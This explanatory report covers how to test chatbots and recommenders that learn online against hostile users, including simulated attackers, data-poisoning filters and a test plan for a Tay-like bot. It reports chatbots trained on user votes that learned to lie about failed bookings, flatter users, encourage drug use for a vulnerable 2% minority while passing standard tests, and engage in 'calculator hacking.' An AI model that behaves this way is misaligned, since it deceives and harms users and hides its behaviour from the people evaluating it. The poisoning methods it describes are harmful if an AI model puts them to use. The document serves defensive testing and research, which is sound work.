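Training such an attacker takes many attempts. *Towards Robust Recommendation* (2024), a review, lists inefficient use of data and unstable learning among the method's remaining problems. If an attacker needed 10,000 trials and the system took an hour to retrain after each, the trials would take over a year on one copy of the system. Running many copies at once would take less time but the same amount of computing. *Practical Data Poisoning Attack against Next-Item Recommendation* (2020) avoids most of the retraining by training the attacker on a simulated recommender and estimating the influence of fake data.

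The attacker may then learn to exploit errors in the simulation, so the testers should replay its best sequences on the full copy to check that they work there. They should also watch for abilities that no real user has, such as interacting faster than any human could, an example Ahlgren and colleagues mention. An attack that depends on such speed may still matter if the real product allows automated accounts.

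### Simulating a whole population

In *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users* (2021), a simulation alternates between two models. A recommender R turns a user's history into a short list of items, and a user model U picks from that list. One turn can be written as

listₜ = R(historyₜ)
choiceₜ = U(listₜ, historyₜ)

The list and the choice are then added to the history, which affects the next list. With thousands of users and a recommender that retrains on their choices, this process simulates an online learner.

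Ie, Hsu and colleagues (2019) at Google introduced RecSim, which lets researchers build such populations from interchangeable parts. One part creates users with features such as interests and available time, some of which the recommender cannot see. A second creates the items, and a third decides what each user chooses from a list. A fourth updates the user after each choice, since a disappointing video may leave them less satisfied or less interested in its subject. Google designed RecSim for developing recommenders, but a tester could add fake accounts by making some users choose the attacker's item whenever it appears.

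Mladenov and Hsu say that RecSim does not explicitly aim to simulate every element of user behaviour faithfully. *Interactive Search Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) criticises RecSim's models of users and items as too simple and doubts that developers can set them accurately without enough data. *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users* concedes that realistic simulated users are at least as hard to build as good recommenders, but argues that deliberately extreme ones can still reveal the range of a recommender's behaviour.

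That argument applies better to the attackers than to the other users. A fake account that always picks one item is an extreme user, and a tester can specify it exactly. If 1% of accounts are hostile, their success depends on how the other 99% behave, which RecSim simplifies. Such a simulation can therefore show that an attack is possible more easily than it can show how many accounts the attack would need. Mladenov and Hsu (2021) presented a successor, RecSim NG, partly because the gap between simulation and real use had become more important.

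Two simulators from 2026 give artificial users something closer to a real website. In *Beyond Offline A/B Testing*, an artificial user reads a text page of recommended films, games or books, each with a title and description. If it clicks on one, the next page shows more detail. The recommender is a separate module, so a tester could run the same hostile users against a simple popularity list, matrix factorisation and newer neural methods.

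*PsyBer-Agent* (October 2026) includes WebSim, a platform that shows items in a grid and records what each user saw and clicked. WebSim separates the website from the recommender, which makes it easier to repeat a test with a different model. However, it loads saved versions of recommenders, which can respond to a user's recent clicks without learning from them permanently. To study poisoning, a tester would need to make sure that the platform also retrained the recommender on those clicks.

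### Facebook's WW

RecSim replaces the platform with a model, but Facebook ran its simulated users on its own software, which has hundreds of millions of lines of code. It calls the general method Web-Enabled Simulation (WES) and its own version WW, to suggest a smaller World Wide Web. Ahlgren and colleagues distinguish "platform realism", or how much of the real system a simulation uses, from "end user realism", or how closely the simulated users resemble people.

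WW's simulation is incomplete. Its bots call the platform's internal functions directly instead of going through the user interface, so it could miss a fault there. Most bots that write anything run in an artificial social network. Other bots can observe the real network but cannot act on it.

In one use of Facebook's simulation, a bot learns by reinforcement to find people to scam, and simpler rule-based bots play the possible victims. Engineers then look for changes to the platform that make the scammer less successful without getting in the way of ordinary users. For example, hiding likely victims from strangers might work even if Facebook never identified the scammer. VentureBeat's *Facebook details the AI simulation tool it built to bug-test its platform* (2020) reports that a scenario may need only a few bots, but Facebook designed the system to run thousands of scenarios at once.

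WW can also test for faults that appear only when many users interact. Ahlgren and colleagues estimate that up to 25% of Facebook's most damaging software faults were of this kind. An automatic check suited to WW existed for at least 10% of those, so at the low end the method covered about 2.5% of the total. The simulation did not always need to be highly realistic. On Messenger, bots that only sent each other messages were enough to reveal some faults, which showed up as a drop in the number of messages.

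Ahlgren and colleagues say WW required more computation than any other form of testing Facebook had. They also describe an unsolved problem that any developer of an online learner would share. When engineers protect the platform against one kind of scammer, real scammers will change their methods, so the simulated ones have to keep learning too. The paper mostly sets out plans, and in July 2020 Meta's *A Facebook-scale simulator to detect harmful behaviors* still described the project as research only. Neither source shows that WW had predicted an attack that later happened.

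### Harm aimed at a few users

Williams and colleagues simulated the whole cycle of conversation, voting and retraining for a chatbot that began as a safety-trained version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The chatbot talked to simulated users, who gave thumbs up or down. The researchers trained it on those votes with KTO, then repeated the cycle with the new version until the users' satisfaction stopped rising. The conversations started from 128,000 different points across four situations.

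In the first situation, a chatbot acting as a therapist discussed personal problems with users, such as a temptation to use drugs. In the second, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and got an error message that the user couldn't see. In the third, users wanted advice about something harmful they had never done, and in the fourth, they asked political questions. The researchers first assumed that all users would reward bad answers that pleased them. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot learned to encourage drug use, claim that failed bookings had succeeded, play down risks and agree with extreme political views.

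Few real users would reward a therapist for encouraging addiction, so the researchers divided that chatbot's users into two groups. Most gave good ratings to sound advice. A minority, whose descriptions suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, rewarded encouragement of addiction. Even when this minority made up only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognise them and gave harmful answers almost exclusively to them.

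A simple calculation shows why training can teach a chatbot to identify such a small group. Suppose each user rewards only answers that suit their group. With 2% of users in the minority, a chatbot that gives everybody sound advice gets 98% of the possible reward, and one that encourages everybody gets 2%. A chatbot that can tell the groups apart gets all of it. Ordinary users still get sound advice when the chatbot learns the difference, so their votes don't discourage the change.

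The 2% were vulnerable users, and nobody in the simulation was trying to corrupt the chatbot. Williams and colleagues mention deliberate poisoning as one reason users might reward harmful behaviour. A hostile group whose members all claimed to share a trait could perhaps teach a chatbot to mistreat real people with that trait. This would resemble the triggered attacks of Weeks and colleagues, except that the trigger would be a kind of person instead of a word.

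Standard tests mostly failed to reveal the problem. Even when every user rewarded bad answers, training often left scores for flattery and toxicity unchanged. When only the 2% minority did, the scores matched the original model's. Tests with fresh neutral users would also have missed the harm, because the chatbot behaved well with them. Testers therefore also need fresh users from every group the system might learn to treat differently, especially those whose feedback is easiest to exploit.

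The researchers tried two remedies inside the simulation. Adding ordinary safety data had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training data, but it improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations before training often helped. In the booking situation, however, this stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings but led it to talk users out of their trips. Testing the remedies on a fixed model would not have revealed either effect.

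The study involved no real users, and the researchers acknowledge that some of the situations were unrealistic. In the advice situation, for example, people who took the harmful action always had a good experience and rated the chatbot more highly afterwards. The pattern also appeared in a second family of models, Gemma 2, but the largest had 27 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards. The study does not estimate how many users of a live product vote this way, but it shows that the training process can find and exploit a small minority if one exists.

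### What to measure

Ahlgren and colleagues note that WW can report failures as percentages, whereas older software tests only pass or fail. Percentages suit a system that learns online, which may give a bad answer to one user in a thousand. Five measures cover most of what a developer would want to know.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Harm at hostile share s | p(s) − p(0), where p is the share of questions from fresh users that get a harmful answer |
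| Interactions to first failure | The number of hostile messages before the first harmful answer |
| Spread | The harm to uninvolved users divided by the harm to the attackers, with the same questions from both |
| Persistence | The fraction of the harm that remains after a given number of honest interactions |
| Recovery time | The time or number of interactions until the harm falls below a chosen limit and stays there |

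Subtracting p(0) excludes the bad behaviour that would have occurred without an attack. If 0.2% of answers are harmful in the control run and 1.2% are harmful after an attack, the attack added one percentage point. The testers should still report p(0), because that harm also affects users.

The time to first failure depends on who receives the failing answer. An attacker may get abuse out of the system with a single message, while an uninvolved user may see it only after thousands of messages, or never. Some runs will end without a failure. The testers should report the time to failure in these runs as longer than the test, because leaving them out would lower the average and make the system look weaker than it is.

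Spread distinguishes a trick that affects only the attackers' conversations from learning that affects everyone. It is zero if only the attackers see the bad behaviour and close to one if everyone does. The comparison works only if the attackers' accounts and the fresh accounts send the same messages. Otherwise, a bot that mostly abuses rude people, like the lightly poisoned bots Weeks and colleagues studied, would appear to single out the attackers.

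Persistence and recovery time both measure how quickly the harm fades. If it fades like a running average with an α of 0.01, about 37% of it remains after 100 honest inputs (persistence), and it takes about 300 to bring it below 5% (recovery time). The testers should time an emergency repair separately, starting when the harm begins, because noticing the problem may take longer than fixing it.

### A test plan for a bot like Tay

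Suppose a company plans to release a public chatbot that resembles Tay. The chatbot answers from a shared database, adds filtered conversations to that database every four hours, and has twenty built-in games, one of which repeats whatever a user types. These numbers are invented.

Each run simulates one day of 10,000 conversations, of which 0, 1, 5, 20 or 50% are hostile. Each share above zero is tested separately with scripts, replays, language models and a trained attacker, which makes 17 combinations including the control with no hostile conversations. The testers run every combination 20 times with six updates during the day and 20 times with updates switched off. This takes 680 runs and 6.8 million conversations, not counting the trained attacker's practice.

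Repeating a simulated attack matters because a bot that picks some of its answers at random can go wrong in one run and not in the next. If an attack succeeds in 10% of runs, the chance of seeing it succeed at least once is 41% in five runs and 88% in twenty.

Paid people would be too expensive for most of these cells. The company could use them only at a hostile share of 1%, where five runs take 500 hostile conversations, and then add their best ideas to what the scripts and language models use.

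To trace what the bot learns, the testers give each hostile account a harmless nonsense phrase, such as "the gravel ministers sing", which the account tries to make the bot say. Nobody else uses these phrases and the launch data doesn't contain them, so if the bot says one to a new user, it must have learned it from an attacker.

| Cell | What an echo function would produce | What learning from users would produce |
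|---|---|---|
| 0% hostile, updates on or off | No planted phrases | No planted phrases |
| 1% hostile, updates off | Planted phrases in the attackers' own conversations, from the first successful command | Nothing |
| 1% or 5% hostile, updates on | The same as with updates off | Planted phrases may reach fresh users after an update |
| 20% or 50% hostile, updates on | More echoes in total, but no more per command | Planted phrases probably reach more fresh users |
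| Attack over, ordinary users only | The command still works for anyone who tries it | Planted phrases fade, persist or spread further |

The test condition that needs the fewest conversations would reveal the echo function. With updates off, a script could try a planted phrase in each of the twenty games in about twenty conversations. Tay's attackers took almost six hours to find the command. Raising the share of hostile users adds nothing to this part of the test, because one person is enough to trigger the function.

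If the bot learned from the attackers, it would repeat planted phrases to fresh users, but only with updates on. The cells at 50% show whether the attackers can teach the bot a phrase at all, and those at 1% show whether a small group could do it. If the bot insults people in the control runs without using a planted phrase, even with updates off, the insults probably come from the launch data.

A bot can also store what it has echoed and repeat it to somebody else later. To check for this, the testers add runs with updates on and the repeating game disabled. If planted phrases stop reaching new users, they were entering the database through the game.

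A filter that blocks abuse would let nonsense phrases through, so testing with them shows which routes are open but not what abuse would get past the filter. The testers repeat the worst cells on the isolated copy with real abuse, including reworded abuse. After the attack, they restore one copy from its launch version and delete the hostile accounts' conversations from another. They then search both copies for the planted phrases and for close variants that may have survived the deletion.

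## What can a simulated attack show, and what does it miss?

If a simulated bot gives an ordinary user a phrase that only the attackers used, that one reply proves that attackers can cause this behaviour under the conditions of that run. Those conditions include the update rule, the share of feedback that was hostile, what the attackers knew and how closely the simulated bot matched the real product. If no run goes wrong, the testers know only that the attacks they tried did not work. Neither result shows how often the real public would cause a failure.

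### What 300 clean runs are worth

Suppose each run has the same chance p of failing and the runs are independent. The chance that N runs all stay clean is

(1 − p)ᴺ

With p at 1% and N at 300, this is about 4.9%. If the true failure rate were 1% or more, the testers would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing 300 clean runs. They can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. For other large values of N, the upper limit at the same confidence is roughly 3/N.

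A run is a whole simulated history, with all its messages and updates, so 300 harmless replies within one run count as only one observation. The test plan for a bot like Tay allowed 20 runs for each combination of conditions. Twenty runs without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 14%. Even a 1% rate may be too high, because if each run represents a day, a bot that fails on 1% of days has a 97% chance of failing at least once in a year.

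The runs also have to be independent. A language model that plays the attacker 300 times with the same instructions may keep trying the same few ideas. If the 300 runs cover only 30 ideas, each tried ten times with the same result, the limit rises from 1% to nearly 10%.

The most important condition is that future attackers come from the same distribution as the simulated ones. Suppose one trick always works, but the simulated attackers try it in only one run in 1,000. The testers then have a 74% chance of seeing no failures in 300 runs, and they would be right to conclude that the failure rate for those attackers is below 1%. That conclusion no longer holds once somebody posts the trick on a forum, because anyone who reads the post can use it every time.

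*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to learn more from a test that finds no bad behaviour. The method estimates how often each prompt would produce the behaviour if sent repeatedly, even if it didn't the first time. In the paper's data, the probabilities for the most dangerous prompts rose predictably with the number of prompts sampled. If p is the highest probability among n prompts, then −log(−log p) rises linearly with log n.

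For example, if the worst of 100 prompts works once in 10,000 attempts and the worst of 1,000 works once in 1,000, the exponent has fallen by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If it keeps falling by a quarter with each tenfold increase in prompts, it reaches about 1.7 at 100,000 prompts, and the worst of them works about once in 50 attempts. Jones and colleagues used samples of at most 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst of up to 90,000, and their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time.

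The forecasts assume that prompts in real use come from the same source as the test prompts and that attackers do not adapt. The models also did not change during the tests. To estimate an attack's chance of success against a system that learns online, a tester would have to treat the whole attack as one prompt and repeat it many times, retraining the system each time.

### Why testers cannot cover every history

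Even a very simple learner has too many possible input histories to test them all. A running average with an α of 0.05 that receives 90 honest inputs of 0 and 10 hostile inputs of 1 ends at 0.40 if the hostile inputs come last, and at 0.004 if they come first. These 100 inputs can be ordered in about 17 trillion ways, even though they have only two different values.

An attacker who reacts to the system's replies has many more possible strategies than one who follows a fixed script. Suppose an attacker sends five messages, each chosen from two options, and gets one of two replies each time. There are 32 fixed scripts. A reactive strategy specifies a message for every possible sequence of earlier replies, which takes 31 choices, so there are more than two billion reactive strategies.

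After launch, the live system's history also diverges from the simulated runs, and it may soon reach a state that none of them passed through. If the developer then changes the filter or the retraining schedule, the old runs tested a different update rule. Retesting each new version helps, but the remaining risks add up. If each of 100 versions had an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure would be 63%.

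Knowing how a system learns can make up for not testing every case. Testers of the running average don't need to try 17 trillion input orders, because the formula shows that late inputs count most. With a large language model, nobody can work out the worst order from a formula, so testers have to search for it.

### Searching for the worst case

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) showed how many attempts a guided search can save. One test case was a simulated humanoid that had learned to stand. The typical version fell about once in 110,000 attempts. A tester choosing starting positions at random could make 300,000 attempts, more than the humanoid's whole training had taken, and still have a 6.5% chance of seeing no fall.

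The researchers instead trained a program to predict falls from the records of earlier versions of the same humanoid, which fell much more often. They then tested the final version in the positions where the program predicted a fall was most likely, and typically needed 33 attempts to find one. In a driving simulator, the same method found a crash in about five attempts, compared with 1,000 for random testing.

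The humanoid had stopped learning before the tests, so the result doesn't transfer directly to an online learner. A tester could try something similar by practising attacks on a weakened copy, such as one with no filter, and then using the best ones on the real version. This would miss attacks that work only because of the filter. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that their method fails if the final version goes wrong in ways the earlier ones did not. They also tried simply repeating the situations that had caused failures in training, but for one humanoid this found none of the failures that existed.

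How much testers learn from a failed search therefore depends on how reliably the search finds weaknesses that exist. They can measure this by planting weaknesses in a copy of the system and counting how many the search finds. Suppose they start with a 50% belief that the system has a serious weakness. If the search detects 80% of such weaknesses but finds none, the chance falls to 17%. If it detects only 20%, the chance falls only to 44%. Planted weaknesses may be easier to find than natural ones, so this method probably overestimates the search's detection rate.

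A mathematical proof can sometimes replace the search. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, consider an attacker who sees everything the learner does and adapts to it. Each input is hostile with a fixed probability ε, and the attacker can choose any hostile input z within a permitted range. For any function V of the learner's state θ, the long-run average harm can't exceed the largest possible value of

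harm(θ) + E[V(θ′)] − V(θ)

where θ′ is the state after the next update. V works best when it measures how much future harm the current state already implies.

The running average makes a short example. Let honest inputs be 0, let hostile ones lie between 0 and 1, and let the harm be the average m itself. A displacement of m fades by a factor of 1 − α at each step, so it causes m/α of harm in total, and that can serve as V. The expression becomes

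m + [(1 − α)m + αεz]/α − m/α = εz

Since z is at most 1, the average harm over time is at most ε. If 1% of inputs are hostile, no attack strategy can raise the average harm above 0.01, even one that nobody has thought of. A test on clean inputs could never establish this limit.

The proof assumes that hostile inputs arrive at random at a steady rate, which isn't true when a crowd turns up on one afternoon. The bound also applies only to average harm over a long period, so harm could be much greater for short spells. Bose and colleagues computed bounds for estimating averages and for simple linear classifiers, and left more complex learners to future work.

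### Do simulated users behave like real ones?

Simulated users are usually more polite and helpful than people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 language models play the customer in the same 165 airline and shopping tasks, with the same AI assistant. The assistant completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite and 1% were short, compared with 15% and 29% of people's messages. Simulated customers also tended to give all the details at once. When the assistant made a mistake, they tended to try another approach quietly, while people complained.

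In a small trial, Zhou and colleagues tried to correct these differences by giving one model instructions based on their findings. Some of its habits became more human, but its overall score for resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. *UserProxyBench* (2026), which tests whether simulated users stick to their assigned role, makes clear that following instructions well is a separate quality from being realistic.

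*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an assistant's success rate on shopping tasks varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the user. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. A bot that looks safe with simulated users may therefore have been tested less well for some groups than for others.

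The gap also appears outside customer service. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 simulators with real people in WildChat, a collection of a million conversations with chatbots. It grouped conversations by how the user behaved and measured how differently real and simulated users were spread across the groups. On coding tasks, two sets of real users differed by 0.028, where 0 means no difference, while the best simulator differed from real users by 0.246. Combining simulators with different habits gave a closer match to real users, which is a good reason to use several models in an attack test.

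Mehri and colleagues distinguish behaviour that appears only in simulation from real behaviour that simulators fail to reproduce. In a search for attacks, the first mostly wastes time, but failing to reproduce real behaviour can leave a real weakness hidden.

None of these studies used hostile users. A model trained to be helpful would probably give up too early or attack too politely when playing one, which would make the system under test look more resistant to attack than it is. But a tester can tell a simulated attacker exactly what to aim for, so the gap between simulated and real users could be smaller for attackers than for customers.

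### What real feedback contains

Users can give hostile feedback in the form of praise. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied how people react to a chatbot's answers in conversations from WildChat and Chatbot Arena. In the conversations they labelled by hand, more than half of users' later messages contained feedback. Most of it was negative, such as a correction or a rephrased request, and praise was rare. The requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. When Liu and colleagues read examples, they found users praising the model for answering improper requests, sometimes to encourage it to do harmful things.

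A simulation in which attackers only insult the bot would miss this tactic. A developer who trained the model on praise would teach it to comply with such requests, and a filter for abusive feedback would not catch the problem because the feedback contains only thanks. The difference in toxicity was small, though, and in WildChat the requests that drew praise were also the best written on average.

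Real users also notice faults that language models miss. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, asked two models to improve faulty answers, with and without the user's feedback. On real conversations, feedback raised the share of faults that the larger model fixed from 70% to 89%, and the smaller model's share from 26% to 53%. A stronger model then compared each pair of revisions. When only the revision made with feedback had fixed the fault, the stronger model preferred that revision 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one.

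The exact figures for real conversations are uncertain because a language model also judged whether each fault was gone, and its judgments agreed only weakly with those of human checkers. Agreement was strong in a second experiment, in which the researchers had planted the faults. In that experiment, the judge chose correctly 55% of the time for the larger model and 81% for the smaller one.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found that models were less accurate at judging problems they could not fix without help. This matters for simulated attacks, in which one language model often plays the user and another judges whether the bot's answers are harmful. If both share the bot's blind spots, the simulated user won't complain about a harmful answer, the judge will mark it as harmless, and the testers will miss it. Having people read a sample of the answers judged harmless would reveal some of these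 mistakes.

### Checking a simulation against live use

OpenAI has compared how models behave in simulation and in live use on ordinary traffic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They counted several kinds of misbehaviour in these replies, then counted them again in live conversations after the release.

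In 13 cases, the rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by at least half, and the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them. Predictions based on difficult prompts that had caused trouble before were right in 7, about as good as tossing a coin. Tests built from hard cases can show what might go wrong, but this result suggests that they are a poor way to estimate how often it will happen.

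The simulation predicted exact rates less well. For GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming that rates would stay the same as the previous model's. Its worst forecast, for a type of cheating called calculator hacking, was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. The researchers attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test environment and the live product, even though they work at the company that runs both. An outside tester would probably find it even harder to reproduce the live product accurately.

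The method produces one reply per conversation from a fixed model, so it doesn't measure learning, and the users weren't attacking as a group. None of these studies compares a simulated attack with a live one on the same learner. The vote-rigging researchers came closer, but they kept their rigged votes off the live leaderboard. Such comparisons are hard to arrange because a realistic live attack could harm the product's users. A company that had suffered a real attack could use its logs to check whether its simulation would have predicted the damage.

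### Lee's case for learning in public

In his apology for Tay, Peter Lee argued that simulation could never be enough. MSPoweruser's *Here's how Tay went wrong, and what Microsoft is doing about it* quotes him as writing that developers need to "iterate with many people and often in public forums". He added that they should enter each forum with great caution and improve step by step.

The evidence on simulated users supports Lee's view that developers need real people. But a developer can start with a few hundred or a few thousand users and delay updates until staff have reviewed what the system would learn, so the evidence doesn't support starting with an unlimited public release. Lee's argument is weak for Tay's echo function, which a script could have found, and stronger for the strange sentences Tay produced without a user dictating them.

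A staged release can also miss attacks, because its small first stage, like Microsoft's user studies, may include nobody who would organise one, and a would-be attacker may wait for a larger audience. Ordinary users can miss problems too, as OpenAI found when people in its small trial liked the flattering version of GPT-4o.

Delaying updates makes a staged release safer but less informative. An attacker who can't see a message's effect for weeks has little to adapt to, so the trial shows almost nothing about the adaptive attacks that faster updates would allow later. The users also create only one history, so a month without a failure counts as a single clean run, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95%. A developer could get ten histories by dividing the users among ten separate copies, but each copy would then learn from a tenth as many people.

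| Question | Simulated attack | Staged release |
|---|---|---|
| What will people try that the testers didn't think of? | A trained attacker may find some of it | Real users reveal some of it, if the group includes people with a reason to try |
| What if half of the input is hostile? | Testers can find out without harming anyone | Testing this would expose real users to the result |
| Did a particular filter or update cause the failure? | Testers can repeat the run with only that changed | Testers can compare groups, but can't replay the same history |
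| How far does honest input dilute an attack? | The answer depends on how realistic the simulated users are | Honest users supply real input, though only from the people admitted |
| How will a crowd behave once it shares a trick? | Testers have to guess | A small, private trial gives a crowd little reason to form |

Simulation makes sense as the first step because its failures harm nobody and developers can fix them with little effort. Developers can then replace some of the simulated honest users' conversations with real ones from a small release, which makes the next simulation more realistic. Before each expansion, the developer could record how much harm the simulation predicts for the share of hostile users seen so far, then compare that forecast with what happens. If the forecasts are repeatedly too low, the developer also has good reason to distrust simulations that show no harm.

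## Which safeguards limit what hostile users can teach a system?

Developers can block hostile input at several points between a user's message and the release of an updated system. They can discard suspicious messages, give less weight to input from suspicious users, limit how much one account can contribute and make fake accounts hard to create. They can also wait before updating, test every update and keep an old version to restore. Each safeguard stops some attacks, but attackers can get around all of them.

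| Safeguard | What it stops | How an attacker gets round it |
|---|---|---|
| Filter messages | Obvious abuse and extreme values | Write hostile input that looks ordinary |
| Judge users | Accounts that are hostile most of the time | Behave well most of the time |
| Cap each user's influence | One account sending thousands of messages | Use more accounts |
| Make accounts costly | Large numbers of cheap fake accounts | Pay the price, or recruit real people |
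| Delay updates | Short bursts, and quick trial and error | Keep the attack going for longer |
| Test each update | Damage that the test covers | Aim at something the test leaves out |
| Keep an old version | Lasting damage, once somebody notices it | Go unnoticed until every saved version contains the damage |

### Filters on single messages

*An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2019) studies four filters for simple classifiers that learn online. It assumes an attacker who knows exactly which inputs each filter will accept.

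The simplest filter rejects any input above a certain size. Wang and colleagues prove that an attacker can always defeat this filter quickly by sending many inputs of permitted size that all push the system in the same direction. If each input closes 5% of the remaining gap to the attacker's target, 45 inputs close 90% of the original gap and 90 inputs close 99%.

Another safeguard is to have a trusted person or program label the inputs, even if an attacker chooses them. This fails if correctly labelled inputs can still teach the classifier to make mistakes. The attack on the spam filter SpamBayes used emails that really were spam, so labelling them correctly didn't prevent it.

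The other two filters compare each input with honest examples collected beforehand. One rejects inputs that are too far from the average example with the same label. The other, known as Slab, measures distance only in the direction that separates the two classes:

score = |(μ₊ − μ₋) · (x − μ_y)|

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the average examples of the two classes, x is the new input, and μ_y is the average for the class x is labelled as. If the task is to tell a handwritten 7 from a 1, an image labelled 7 gets a high score when it looks like a 1. An odd-looking 7 gets a low score if it is odd in ways unrelated to the difference between the two digits. Slab can therefore be strict about differences that separate the classes and still accept most honest input. It was the strongest of the filters tested, and could stop the attacker from reaching their target while keeping 70% to 80% of honest examples.

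In a more realistic test, 10% of the inputs came from an attacker who couldn't choose when they arrived. Slab again did best and the size limit did worst, but the damage also depended on how hard the task was. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with two invented tasks, each protected only by a size limit. In the first, every honest example contained everything the classifier needed to know, and an attacker who added one input for every ten honest ones could cause errors on at most 10% of honest examples. In the second, there were 10,000 features and each honest example carried information about just one. The same attacker could almost certainly cause errors on at least half of the first million honest examples, because a single hostile input could push all 10,000 features slightly in the wrong direction.

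The filters mostly worked best when set to keep 70% or 90% of honest examples, which meant discarding the other 30% or 10%. Wang and colleagues also assume that the developer builds the comparison filters from clean data that the attacker can't alter. Such a filter goes out of date as honest behaviour changes. If the developer refits it to recently accepted input, the attacker can shift it gradually, as with the 2006 detector that retrained on every point it accepted.

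### Judging users as well as messages

One odd message is weak evidence that a user is hostile, but several from the same account are much stronger evidence. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested this idea in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, using a benchmark called SafetyMix. A classifier had to learn to tell safe chat messages from unsafe ones using messages and labels from users. It had only 200 training examples, about ten per user, and half of the users were trolls. The messages came from paid workers, and the researchers added the trolls' false labels artificially.

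The filter by example divides the data into parts, trains a model on all but one, and compares its predictions with the users' labels in the remaining part. It repeats this for every part, then discards the examples whose labels don't match the predictions. The filter by user finds mismatches the same way but discards all examples from users who have too many.

Suppose a developer drops any user whose labels differ from the model's on at least three of ten examples. If honest users' labels differ from the model's 5% of the time, this rule will wrongly drop about 1% of those users. It will catch almost every troll who reverses 80% of labels. A troll who reverses only one label in ten has about a 7% chance of getting caught, ignoring other disagreements. But each such account contributes one false label in ten instead of eight, so the attacker needs eight times as many accounts to do the same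 damage.

The best overall method in SafetyMix dropped the worst users and then filtered the remaining users' messages one by one. The table shows the classifier's error rate on clean test messages. Safe and unsafe messages count equally, so random guessing would give 50%.

| Type of troll | What the trolls do | No defence | Filter by example | Filter by user and example | Perfect removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
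| None | All users are honest | 4% | 5% | 5% | 4% |
| Standard | Reverse 80% of labels on ordinary messages | 31% | 19% | 12% | 8% |
| Master | Reverse 80% of labels on messages that are hard to judge | 29% | 18% | 11% | 5% |
| Safe | Mark everything safe | 21% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| Unsafe | Mark everything unsafe | 22% | 21% | 10% | 5% |
| Lazy | Label at random 80% of the time | 16% | 8% | 8% | 6% |
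| Gaslight | Submit only subtle unsafe messages and mark them safe | 21% | 31% | 28% | 5% |

Filtering by user alone gave an error rate of 23% against standard trolls, which was worse than filtering by example. It discarded the trolls' correct labels too, and with so little data the classifier needed them. Ju and colleagues also tried a softer method that gives each example the score

αf + (1 − α)g

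where f measures how well the label agrees with the model, g is the average of f over the user's other examples, and α sets the balance between them. A borderline message then survives if its author is otherwise reliable. This method brought the error rate down to 15% against standard trolls, and left it at 4% when everyone was honest.

Gaslight trolls defeated every filter, and the combined method did worse against them than no defence. Ju and colleagues suggest that this was partly due to a lack of correctly labelled examples of such subtle abuse. A model that learns from the trolls' labels will tend to agree with them. Filtering by example caught only 12% of the gaslight trolls' messages, and 71% of the messages it discarded were honest. Adding user-level filtering raised the share caught to 63%, but about a third of the discarded messages were still honest.

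Assuming that half of all users are hostile is extreme for an established product, though a new bot might occasionally face that proportion. The experiment also covered only one round of training, so it doesn't show whether errors would shrink or build up when each new model helps filter the next batch.

### What the public sent BlenderBot 3

Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, analysed 227,637 conversations between the public and Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3 from its first three and a half months online. They counted 26% of the conversations as adversarial, meaning that a safety classifier flagged more than 5% of the messages, a threshold they admit is fairly arbitrary.

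Paid reviewers judged 45% of the human messages in adversarial conversations to be good, compared with 75% in the others, so a developer who discarded every adversarial conversation would lose a lot of usable material. Much of the misleading feedback came from apparently ordinary users. The reviewers judged 46% of the replies that users had flagged as inappropriate to be good, including 44% of those flagged in conversations that weren't adversarial. They judged 90% of replies with a thumbs up to be good and 83% of those with no feedback, so a thumbs up added only a little information.

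Ju and colleagues checked their approach on 527 human messages that paid workers had labelled as good or bad, taken from 81 of the bot's conversations. An existing safety classifier identified the bad messages more accurately when its score took account of the user's other messages. This supports judging users in a real product, but the researchers tested only detection and did not retrain the chatbot on the filtered conversations.

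Xu and colleagues trained a new version, BlenderBot 3x. They used the reviewers' judgments and users' feedback to build a model that scored messages, and trained the chatbot towards good replies and away from bad ones. Reviewers rated 94.4% of the new version's replies as good, up from 85.3%. A chatbot can evidently improve by learning from a public that includes many trolls, at least when a company pays people to check some of what the public says. As far as anyone reported, these trolls were not working together to change what the bot learned.

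### Repairing what a filter misses

Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimus*, start from the assumption that a toxicity filter will miss things. Optimus replaces each toxic reply the filter finds with a polite one, so the model sees a good answer to the same provocation. After ordinary training on this repaired data, a further round teaches the model to prefer the polite reply to the toxic one. It uses DPO, which learns from pairs of answers and maximises

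log σ(β(r_polite − r_toxic))

Each r is the logarithm of how much more likely the reply has become since the extra round began, σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and β controls how much the model can change. Ideally, the model learns a general preference that also covers toxic examples the filter missed.

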